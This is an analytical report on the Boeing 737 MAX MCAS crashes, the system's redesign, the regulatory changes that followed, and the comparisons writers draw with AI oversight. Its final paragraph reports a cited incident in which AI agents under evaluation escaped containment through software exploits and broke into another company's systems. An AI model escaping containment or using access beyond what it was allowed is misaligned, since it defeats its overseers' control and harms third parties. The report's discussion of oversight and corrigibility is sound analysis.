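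The NTSB also disputed the transcript, saying that EAIB had omitted key statements by the crew and added commentary to a text that the whole international team had prepared. EAIB's own report gives some support to this complaint. Its narrative has the captain saying "cut it" during the second MCAS activation, where the published transcript has him saying "Do it like this". The narrative's wording suggests that the captain thought of the cutout switches before the first officer did.

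BEA regretted that EAIB had removed passages showing the first officer's difficulties. It believed he was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, perhaps because he had so little experience. In the published transcript, he misses one of the captain's requests to the controllers, but he also proposes the cutout. The report would have been more useful if EAIB had examined both, along with what the airline's training had prepared him to do.

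### Could the crew have recovered?

The flight data support the NTSB up to the point when the crew cut power to the stabilizer motor. The captain's nine-second input showed that the motor could still move the stabilizer while he was pulling hard. About 12 more seconds at the same rate would have returned the stabilizer to 4.6 units, its position before MCAS first activated, and MCAS could not have interfered while he held the switch. The crew could then have cut the power and flown the aircraft much as the Lion Air 043 crew did, so "unrecoverable" is too strong a word for what MCAS had done by that point.

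Crews who repeated the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator felt it was instinctive to trim until the force on the column eased, although they noted that this took longer than pilots normally hold the switch. These crews knew which fault they were reproducing, so the captain of Lion Air 610 is better evidence. He trimmed against MCAS for more than five minutes without knowing what it was.

Reducing thrust earlier would also have helped. If the crew had followed the unreliable airspeed checklist, they would have reduced thrust before the flaps came up, and the lower speed would have put less load on the column and the wheel. But the captain had reasons not to reduce thrust. His column and speed display both warned that he was close to a stall, and with engines mounted below the wing, less thrust tends to lower the nose, which he could already barely keep up.

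The NTSB's argument is much weaker for the period after the power was off. The procedure then relied on the manual wheel, which the first officer could not turn. EAIB's analysis attributes this to the captain's pull on the column rather than to the speed, because the wheel was also very hard to turn in tests at 220 knots. Those tests show that slowing down might not have been enough to free the wheel, but they don't justify ruling out speed as a factor. For the same elevator deflection, the air load at 340 knots is about 2.4 times the load at 220. At a lower speed, the captain might also have been able to hold the column alone, leaving the first officer both hands for the wheel.

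Boeing's training manual also allows pilots to ease their pull on the column so that the trim wheel will turn, a method they call the roller coaster. This would have been very dangerous at 1,500 feet above the airport. By 05:43 the aircraft was about 6,200 feet above the airport, which made the method more plausible, but there is no sign that either pilot thought of it.

Restoring power gave the crew a better chance than turning the trim wheel by hand, because they had altitude and the electric trim worked again. If they had held the trim switch for about 12 seconds and then cut the power, they would probably have regained control. Instead they made two short inputs, and the second started the five-second wait before MCAS could activate again. Restoring power violated the November instructions, but following them would have left the crew with a trim wheel they could not turn and a control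 column they were struggling to hold.

A recovery was therefore physically possible, and for much of the flight it required only a long press on a thumb switch. The NTSB's statement does not show how many crews would have managed it. The NTSB had pointed out in 2019 that the crews in both accidents did not respond as Boeing and the FAA had assumed, and it repeated in its comments on flight 302 that a design must account for expected human behaviour. A crew who did everything right could have saved the aircraft, but in November 2018 the FAA had to decide whether warned crews would recover reliably enough for the fleet to keep flying.

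## How MCAS was redesigned and what the rules now require

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA took the safe landing of flight 043 as evidence that an average crew who had never heard of MCAS could work out the fault and handle it with existing procedures. By November 2020 it had abandoned that view, writing in its summary of the redesign that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure (FAA). The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after more than 60,000 staff hours of review. Its own staff made every finding of compliance for the MCAS changes and delegated none to Boeing.

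### The old and new control laws

Boeing kept MCAS because the MAX still needs it to meet the rules on column force. The new version starts at the same angles of attack as the old one in normal operation and moves the stabilizer at the same rate, 0.27 degrees a second. The table shows what changed.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack source | One vane | Both vanes |
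| Vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees | No effect on MCAS | MCAS and Speed Trim shut down for the rest of the flight |
| Condition for activating | Reading is above the threshold | Reading rises through the threshold after the flaps are up and the autopilot is off |
| After the pilot uses the trim switch | Waits five seconds, then can issue a whole new command | Can only finish what is left of the same command |
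| Nose-down trim in one high-angle event | No limit on the total | At most 2.5 degrees in total, less at high Mach |
| Repeated events | No limit on the total | MCAS and Speed Trim shut down while the column can still control pitch |
| Faulty computer | No trim monitor between the two computers | Each computer checks the other's trim commands |

The comparison of the vanes begins once the flaps are up, and the system shuts down only if the disagreement lasts for a set time. The 5.5-degree limit allows for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow, since even healthy vanes on opposite sides of the nose rarely read exactly alike. Both accident aircraft far exceeded the limit, with vanes about 21 degrees apart on Lion Air 610 and more than 50 on Ethiopian 302.

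A vane can also waver by less than 5.5 degrees. To smooth this out, the computer uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the left vane reads a steady 4 degrees while the right one swings between 2 and 6. Starting from zero, the computer gets 2, then 4, and stays at 4 while the right vane keeps swinging.

MCAS can still run on a single angle-of-attack sensor, but only when the aircraft has detected an electrical fault in the other and discarded its reading. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because such a failure would produce a single MCAS command.

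Each flight control computer now recalculates the other's trim commands, because comparing vanes does not protect against a computer that turns good data into a bad command. Boeing and the FAA found an extremely unlikely fault of this kind, inside a single chip, while reviewing the whole trim system. It would again have required a quick response from the pilots. If the two computers' results differ for a total of one second, the working computer takes over and the faulty one can no longer move the stabilizer. At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer moves about 0.27 degrees in that second. Both computers use the same data for this check, so it would not catch a false vane reading.

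### The false vane again

Consider an aircraft in trim at 5 units whose left vane reads far too high from liftoff onwards, with the left computer in command. Under the new law, the flight goes as follows:

1. The captain's column starts to shake, and the captain's speed and altitude displays go wrong, as before.
2. After 10 seconds, the AOA DISAGREE message appears on both pilots' displays.
3. The crew raises the flaps with the autopilot off. The original MCAS would have started here. The new version does nothing, because the reading was already above the threshold and so cannot rise through it.
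4. The computer finds that the vanes disagree and shuts down MCAS and Speed Trim. A master caution light comes on, along with a SPEED TRIM FAIL light that requires no action.
5. The stabilizer is still at 5 units. The pilots trim as usual, and releasing the switch does not start anything.

On both accident flights, the vane was already reading high when the flaps came up, so the condition in step 3 would probably have prevented the first activation even without the vane comparison.

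The comparison could miss an error if both vanes read high by about the same amount, for example because a repair shop had miscalibrated both. Suppose this happens and the readings rise past the threshold after the flaps are up. MCAS runs for seven seconds and moves the stabilizer from 5 units to 3.11, and the pilot responds with a one-second tap of nose-up trim, which brings it back to 3.31. In the original version, if the pilot kept responding with such taps, the stabilizer would hit its stop during the third activation. The new version has only 0.61 degrees of its command left, which it can use only if the angle-of-attack reading is still increasing. The stabilizer therefore gets no lower than 2.70 units, and any further nose-up trim stays in place.

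One full MCAS command can still make the column heavy to hold, as it was for the captain of Ethiopian 302. The redesign is meant to ensure that pilots can control pitch with the column alone, without needing the trim switches or trim wheel, as Aviation Today (2020) reported from the directive.

The last limit in the table is a backstop that the FAA does not expect to be needed, given the other changes. The computer stores the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates, and shuts MCAS down if later activations move the stabilizer too far from that position. The stored position resets after a minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight at a low angle of attack.

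### The other conditions for returning to service

The FAA published its conditions for comment in August 2020, in *14 CFR Part 39* (2020). Airlines had to install the new flight control and display software, reroute wiring, test the angle-of-attack sensors, adopt new procedures and make a readiness flight with each aircraft.

The AOA DISAGREE alert now works on every MAX, whether or not the airline bought the optional angle-of-attack indicator. It also stays on below 400 feet, where the old software could blank it. The alert still requires the vanes to differ by more than 10 degrees, so a 7-degree difference will shut down MCAS without triggering the alert.

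Boeing revised seven checklists and added an eighth, unchanged, to the flight manual. The runaway stabilizer checklist, which had covered only continuous movement, now also covers movement "in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions". The steps that pilots memorise now include controlling airspeed with the thrust levers and using electric trim to reduce the force on the column. The checklist also includes a note that the manual trim wheel is easier to turn at lower speed.

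The AOA DISAGREE checklist, which previously contained no actions for pilots, now refers them to the unreliable airspeed checklist. That checklist has a new step that lets pilots find a reliable airspeed without looking up pitch and power settings in a table.

Every US airline pilot had to complete MAX training before flying the aircraft again, including time in a simulator. Boeing had spent years trying to avoid a simulator requirement. The FAA had to approve each airline's revised training programme, according to the Associated Press (2020). Boeing and the FAA evaluated the new design and procedures with Boeing's own pilots and with airline crews chosen for a range of experience and nationality. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the training together near London.

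The wiring change came from a separate discovery. Some of the stabilizer's trim wires were closer together than a 2007 FAA rule allowed, so a short circuit could have caused a hazard. That rule had applied to the MAX from the start, but not to older 737s. Boeing rerouted the wires in 12 places.

Collins, the sensor manufacturer, added an independent check to the end of its repair instructions to catch a bias like the one on Lion Air 610. Airlines also had to test both sensors on every aircraft by holding each vane at known angles and checking the readings.

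### What Europe and Canada added

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) normally adopts the safety directives of the country where an aircraft was designed, but it wrote its own for the MAX. Its draft, EASA (2020), lists the FAA's directive as "not adopted". EASA and Transport Canada both cleared the aircraft in January 2021, with the same new software but some different conditions.

EASA and Transport Canada let crews pull the circuit breaker to silence a stick shaker once they had established that its warning was false. The FAA's directive didn't include this step. It could have spared the crew of Lion Air 043 more than an hour of noise, but a crew could also silence a real stall warning, or pull the wrong breaker while trying to stop a false one. The procedure's safety therefore depends on the crew's diagnosis, which the revised airspeed checklist should make easier. EASA also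 temporarily barred airlines from using the autopilot on certain high-precision approaches.

EASA also wanted a third source of angle of attack, and Boeing agreed to develop a "synthetic" one, which a computer calculates from other measurements. When the two vanes disagree, the aircraft could use the calculated value to identify the faulty vane and ignore it. That could keep false readings from reaching the stall warning and the airspeed displays, which the MCAS redesign did not do.

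EASA did not make the third source a condition for flying again. It let the MAX return on Boeing's commitment to add it later.

### Objections to the fix

Some engineers and relatives of the victims thought that regulators had fixed MCAS but left too much of the surrounding design unchanged. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, wrote to a Senate committee in 2020 that Boeing should correct other faults besides MCAS before the aircraft flew again. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a Senate Commerce Committee document, classifies all six design issues on the FAA's list as breaches of the certification rules, including three that go beyond MCAS.

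The critics mainly objected to the reliance on two vanes and to the 737's alerting system. Most newer airliners have a central display that lists faults in words and ranks them by urgency. The 737 has a master caution light, which directs pilots to a group of systems, and individual lights on panels around the cockpit. The redesign did not add the help with ranking alerts that the NTSB had recommended in 2019.

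The FAA replied that it had assessed the alerts together with the new software, procedures and training, and found that they met the rules. It also concluded that no failure of the Speed Trim System, which includes MCAS, now requires exceptional skill or immediate action from the pilots. Steve Dickson, then the FAA administrator, said he had "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft (Flying).

The FAA's answer is convincing for MCAS, because two vanes are enough for a function that the computer can safely shut down when they disagree. The same reasoning doesn't work for stall warnings and airspeed, because pilots need them. A crew with a false vane reading no longer has to fight the stabilizer, but until the third source is fitted, they still have a shaking column and two different airspeeds shortly after takeoff. Crews of older 737s had coped with that many times, which supports the FAA's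 decision to let the aircraft fly but is a weaker argument for leaving the problem unfixed.

### The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act

Congress passed this act in December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again. Several of its provisions directly address what went wrong in the original certification.

Section 105 requires a manufacturer to disclose to the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or speed. The manufacturer must also disclose handling qualities that would break the rules without software. MCAS falls under both requirements. The manufacturer must keep this information up to date and can face civil penalties for withholding it. Under such a rule, Boeing could not have avoided disclosure by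 calling MCAS part of Speed Trim, because the duty depends on what a system does.

Two other sections concern assumptions about pilots. Section 115 directed the FAA to require safety assessments that use "realistic pilot response times" for significant changes to an existing airliner, and to require manufacturers to update those assessments when the design changes again. Boeing had not redone its written assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Section 106 limits the FAA's power to delegate work on critical design features to the manufacturer until the agency has checked the human-factors assumptions behind them. Neither section defines a realistic response time, so their effect still depends largely on which research the FAA accepts and how hard its staff press manufacturers to justify their figures.

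Implementation has been slow in places. The FAA did not issue a new rule on system safety assessments until August 2024, although recommendations for one dated back to 2001. The act also required an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency appointed 24 experts in January 2023 and accepted all 53 of their recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing.

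Under Section 116, the FAA could not certify a new airliner model on or after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. The 737 could not meet this standard without a major redesign of its cockpit. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already certified, but Boeing was still trying to certify the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10.

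### The exemption and its price

Boeing missed the deadline for both models. It argued that pilots who move between versions of the MAX are safer with the same alerts in all of them. Victims' families lobbied against an exemption, which would let Boeing keep building aircraft with a system that Congress had just judged outdated for new designs.

In December 2022 Congress granted the exemption but attached a retrofit requirement, as Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* describes. The alerting standard now applies only to models for which the manufacturer applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, which excludes the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Every MAX must eventually have the synthetic angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off false stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. These requirements are roughly what the European and Canadian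 regulators had wanted.

Boeing's argument about common cockpits has some merit, since pilots do switch between models and a mixed fleet could itself cause errors. But the same argument could justify keeping the older system indefinitely, because any improvement makes new aircraft differ from old ones. The retrofit partly avoids this problem by changing existing aircraft too, although it does not give any of them a modern alerting display.

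The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out two deadlines, both counted from the agency's certification of the MAX 10. One year after certification, the FAA may no longer issue an airworthiness certificate for a newly built MAX that lacks the additions. After three years, no one may operate a MAX without them. Every delay in certifying the MAX 10 therefore also postponed the deadline for improving the aircraft already in service.

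The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight control software, crew alerts and engine anti-ice system (FAA (2026)). Southwest Airlines, the first customer, planned to start passenger flights three to six months after receiving its first MAX 7, according to The Points Guy's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 after years of delays*.

The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, with the synthetic angle-of-attack system included. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. That is true only of the act as Congress amended it, because the amendment exempted the MAX 10 from the alerting standard.

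Other regulators make their own decisions. In early December, Transport Canada expected to approve the MAX 10 within weeks, which would let Boeing deliver the first one to the Canadian airline WestJet (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

For the other MAX models, the deadlines are now October 2027 for newly built aircraft and October 2029 for those in service, nearly 11 years after the Lion Air crash. Under its 2025 plan, the FAA still has to certify the additions separately for these models, make sure Boeing sends airlines the instructions in time, and check that US airlines do the work. Until its deadline, a MAX 8 can legally carry passengers with the redesigned MCAS, two angle-of-attack vanes and no third, calculated source of that data.

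## Lessons drawn for automation and AI, tested against the record

MCAS became a case study for writers on human factors, software and artificial intelligence before the crash investigations were complete. They have used it to argue for less automation, more sensors, systems that people can correct, and stronger outside oversight. Some of these arguments depend on claims that the flight data contradict, particularly that the pilots could not override MCAS.

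### Too much automation, or a bad design?

Engineers have often ranked automation on a ten-step scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. On that scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts the two on separate axes, so a design can be high on both. He considers the far end of the automation axis dangerous and places MCAS there as an example of "excessive automation".

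The history of MCAS supports his two measures better than it supports the label. In *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, her 2019 testimony to Congress for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Endsley said that the MCAS on the KC-46 tanker compared two sensors and engaged only once, unlike the MAX's version. Both versions moved the stabilizer without a pilot's command, so they would rank about equally on the ten-step scale. The redesigned MAX version is more automated than the original because the computers also compare the vanes' readings, check each other's commands and shut the function down.

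The original MCAS gave pilots too little control. Pulling the column did not stop it, and pressing the trim switch stopped it, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. How far it could move the stabilizer also mattered, but the ten-step automation scale doesn't measure that. A version limited to 0.6 degrees would get the same rank as one limited to 2.5 degrees.

Shneiderman also writes that the designers left the system out of the manual because they believed it could not fail. Boeing's safety assessment contradicts this, because in it Boeing considered false activations and counted on pilots to stop them. Boeing was instead overconfident about how pilots would respond.

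### Could the pilots override MCAS?

*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) interprets the crashes as a failure of alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend) and corrigibility (whether it is open to human correction), and says that MCAS "could repeatedly activate without human override". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that the pilots of both flights were "unable to override the system before impact".

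Both claims are too strong. The trim switch immediately stopped any MCAS command, and the captain of Lion Air 610 used it to reverse nearly all the trim from 21 activations. The cutout switches stopped MCAS altogether, and the crew of Lion Air 043 used them and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also overrode MCAS completely for about two and a half minutes of their six-minute flight, but still struggled to hold the nose up.

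Pilots could stop MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after they used the thumb switches for electric trim. The cutout switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim and left the stabilizer wherever MCAS had put it. A crew who cut the power too early could then find the manual trim wheel too heavy to turn. Elsewhere in the same paper, Tallam notes that manual overrides took excessive force, which was true of the column and the trim wheel but not of the thumb switches.

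The MAX had two overrides, so designers need to ask not only whether an override exists but also how long it lasts and what condition it leaves the operator in.

Corrigibility is still a useful idea here if it covers more than stopping on command. MCAS stopped whenever a pilot pressed the trim switch, but its control law did not factor in the reason, and its next command could be as large as the last. In the redesigned version, a pilot's trim input no longer resets MCAS so that it can issue another command.

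### Confusion in the cockpit and gaps in the arithmetic

Endsley's testimony explains why the crews could not save the aircraft even though their controls worked. She lists three conditions that make pilots likely to misunderstand automation: it acts when they have not just given it a command, they have gaps in their knowledge of it, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing. All three applied to Lion Air 610. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, but nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause.

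Endsley told Congress that the pilots in both accidents had no previous knowledge of MCAS. That is true of the Lion Air crew but too broad for the Ethiopian crew, who knew about the November 2018 instructions but had little or no chance to practise with them. Endsley argued that a written notice cannot replace experience detecting and responding to a failure.

In *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2019), Bergstra and Burgess describe MCAS as a case of "feature interaction", in which functions that seem reasonable separately do harm together. They point out that a warning about disagreeing vanes meant little to pilots who had never heard of MCAS. They treat the missing warning as a deliberate way to avoid overloading pilots, although it began as a software error. Their point still helps explain why Boeing could postpone the correction so easily, because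 the alert looked like supplementary information when MCAS was left out of the manual.

Boeing's practice of multiplying the chance of a false activation by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft was outside its normal envelope had a similar gap. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, quotes guidance that chances can be combined this way only if the events are independent, and asks whether these two are. They are not, because a false activation can itself push the aircraft out of its normal envelope.

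The error could be large. At the "major" rating's limit of one false activation in 100,000 flight hours, Boeing's multiplication gives one combined event in 100 million hours, well within the "hazardous" limit of one in 10 million. If one false activation in ten drives the aircraft out of the envelope, the combined rate is one in a million hours, ten times the limit. If two in three do, as on the three flights with false activations in service, the rate is one in 150,000 hours. Three flights are far too few to establish the true share, but the calculation needed an estimate of that share, and Boeing's one in 1,000 measured something else.

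The MCAS software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. This kind of problem can arise without any component breaking. Engineers who start their analysis from failed parts would find the faulty angle-of-attack vane but could easily miss how correctly working software would respond to the vane's false reading.

### Were pilots and mechanics decisive?

Boeing at first emphasised Lion Air's maintenance and suggested that the pilots were at fault, according to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024). But Boeing warned every MAX operator about eight days after the crash, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one airline.

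Maintenance was decisive in the Lion Air 610 crash, which a correctly calibrated sensor would have prevented. But it can't explain both accidents, because the airline's mechanics aren't at fault in either account of why the vane on the Ethiopian Airlines plane failed.

The argument that better piloting could have prevented the crashes is harder to dismiss, because pressing the thumb-operated trim switch for longer might have saved either aircraft. Writers who say the pilots had no override leave this out.

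But better flying protects a fleet only if nearly every crew manages it. Endsley cites an experiment that recreated an earlier automation-related accident, in which 10 of 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew. She also cites a study that found 26 such accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013. These figures involve different aircraft and faults, so they don't apply directly to MCAS, but they make it unlikely that the two accident crews were simply unusual.

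An article from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club attributes the crashes to a combination of failures in design, maintenance, operation and regulation. All four contributed, but some were easier to correct than others. Boeing could remove the danger from every MAX by changing the control law, whereas better training and repairs would have had to work on every flight.

### Lufthansa 1829: when three vanes were not enough

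Adding sensors is the simplest engineering lesson from the crashes, but extra sensors do not always stop automation from acting on false readings. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with three angle-of-attack vanes, was climbing out of Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board when its automation pushed the nose down in response to false readings.

The A321's computers include a protection that keeps the wing below its stalling angle. It takes effect above a threshold called AlphaProt, which falls as the Mach number rises. If the pilot then releases the sidestick, the computers adjust the nose until the measured angle of attack matches AlphaProt. BFU (2015), the German accident investigation bureau, described what happened in an interim report:

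1. Eight minutes after takeoff, at about 19,500 feet and −35 degrees Celsius, vanes 1 and 2 froze. The computers went on receiving an angle of about 4.5 degrees.
2. As the aircraft gained speed, AlphaProt fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading.
3. At 08:03:52, just below 31,000 feet, the crew disconnected the autopilot. The protection became active at once and lowered the nose.
4. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose fell from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below, and the descent reached 4,000 feet a minute.
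5. At 08:04:54, the computers rejected the data from vane 3, the only one still working.

Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* explains that the computers discarded the third reading because they took two similar values to be correct. The monitoring did outvote the good vane, vane 3, as people say, but this did not cause the nose-down command, which had begun a minute earlier. The protection used only vanes 1 and 2 while both passed the computers' checks.

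The monitoring compared each reading with the average of all three, so it could not have identified the frozen pair. Suppose the good vane had read 1.5 degrees and the two frozen vanes 4.5. The average is 3.5, so the frozen vanes are 1 degree from it and the good vane is 2 degrees from it. When two wrong readings agree, the correct one is always twice as far from the average as they are, so the computers will reject it first.

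The captain took control and pulled the stick fully back, which commanded the highest angle the protection allowed. That limit had been 5.8 degrees when the autopilot disconnected. Because the frozen reading was lower than the commanded angle, the computers raised the nose, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level.

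He might not have been able to stop it at a higher speed. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) warns that in the worst case even full back stick cannot stop the nose-down command. The maximum angle falls as Mach number rises, so at a high enough speed it could drop below the frozen reading. A dive makes this more likely because it increases speed.

Switching the protection off took much longer. The crew exchanged messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who first suggested turning off the unit that processed vane 3's data, but that changed nothing. The technicians then worked out that the other two vanes had probably frozen, and at 08:59 the crew switched off unit 2. With unit 3 already rejected, the flight controls changed to Alternate Law, a mode without this protection. Fifty-five minutes after the trouble began, the pilots no longer had to hold the stick back, and they landed in Munich.

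These pilots were much better informed than the Lion Air crews. The protection was documented, and the captain had seen its warning band rising unusually fast on his display, but their handbook had no procedure that fitted the fault. Pilots need to know how to turn a system off when its data are wrong, not just that it exists.

Extra vanes greatly reduce the risk from independent failures, but the case also shows that they give much less protection when one cause affects several vanes. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an earlier Airbus flight on which two vanes froze together, that of an A320 lost near Perpignan, France, in 2008. Water left in the two sensors after rinsing had frozen in flight.

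After Lufthansa 1829, EASA ordered airlines to replace certain types of sensor in the captain's and first officer's positions. It still allowed one older type in the standby position, so some aircraft could carry two makes, which are less likely to freeze together. Several vane blockages later prompted a rule, published by the US Department of Transportation, that requires new software in the computers that control the elevators and ailerons.

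If both vanes froze at similar high angles, the comparison in the redesigned MCAS could also miss the fault, leaving the limits on the system's authority as the main protection. The third source planned for the MAX should help because it is calculated and has no vane for ice to jam, although ice can still affect the measurements used in the calculation.

### Did Boeing normalise deviance?

Barkett and colleagues use the MAX to argue that organisations building AI may drift towards disaster without anyone acting in bad faith. Their central idea, the normalisation of deviance, comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. NASA's engineers had seen erosion in the space shuttle's booster seals on earlier missions. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until the seals failed and seven astronauts died.

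Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms behind such a drift, and three fit the development of MCAS well. Commercial pressure led Boeing to protect its training target, divided organisations kept the FAA's training officials from learning that MCAS had been expanded to low speeds, and an employee acting on the FAA's behalf approved a name chosen partly to limit scrutiny.

The fourth, false confidence from earlier successes, fits the record less well. Before October 2018 there was no known run of false MCAS activations in service that Boeing could have learned to accept. The Lion Air aircraft crashed on the flight after the fault first appeared. The closest parallel in development is the simulator test that a pilot judged catastrophic, which Boeing's engineers kept citing for years.

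False confidence played a part in the assumptions about pilots that Boeing carried over from older 737s. It played a part again after the first crash, when the FAA took reassurance from Lion Air 043's earlier safe landing.

Barkett and colleagues overstate the case when they write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture systematically overrode their concerns. The engineers' emails about faulty readings look more like evidence of scattered knowledge than of a warning that managers understood and rejected.

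The proposal for anonymous, no-fault incident reporting also has a limit. The captain of Lion Air 043 filed a report, but it didn't mention the cutout switches, and nobody acted on it before the next flight. A reporting system would have needed to collect better details and get them to someone who could ground the aircraft overnight.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence about AI companies is consistent with drift but does not prove it. It suggests distinguishing drift from learning by examining whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors. That would be better evidence than a resemblance to Boeing.

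### Where the comparison with AI fails

The useful parts of the comparison concern the people around the system. Boeing did not tell pilots about a function that could intervene, assumed that they would react within about four seconds, and enlarged the function in 2016 without redoing the written safety assessment. An AI company could make each of these mistakes with software that works differently. For example, it might give an AI agent new tools while relying on tests done without them. Barkett and colleagues recommend fresh safety evidence for each new generation of AI, whatever the previous generation's record, and the MCAS case supports this well.

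Endsley describes research showing that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to notice trouble and take over. The MAX crews did not have this problem, because they were flying by hand and already knew that something was wrong. But a person who has approved hundreds of correct actions by an AI agent may be paying less attention.

MCAS followed a fixed rule. It did not learn, and it could not assess whether lowering the nose made sense. Tallam attributes "goal misgeneralization" to MCAS, but the same paper defines that term as wrongly applying a learned objective outside the conditions of training, and MCAS had no learned objective. Tallam also counts the lack of learning as a fault and recommends real-time corrective learning, but Boeing fixed MCAS without adding any. A system that learned from the Lion Air sensor would have been learning from readings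 that were 21 degrees too high.

Because MCAS followed a fixed rule, engineers could calculate what it would do with a bad reading, and regulators could check that the new limits held. Boeing could have found the danger by working through its own control law with one vane stuck high. A large AI model has no comparably short rule to work through, and testers can try only a sample of the situations it may face. Barkett and colleagues accept that AI failures are harder to measure and trace than failures in physical machinery. The MAX therefore shows what can happen when a company neglects an analysis it could have done, but it offers little help where nobody yet knows how to do the analysis.

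Switching off an AI agent may also differ from switching off MCAS. The cutout switches had to stop only one motor. Once the Ethiopian crew had cut the power, MCAS could only send commands to the dead motor, and it had no means of looking for another way to move the stabilizer. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their containment through a chain of software exploits and broke into another company's systems.
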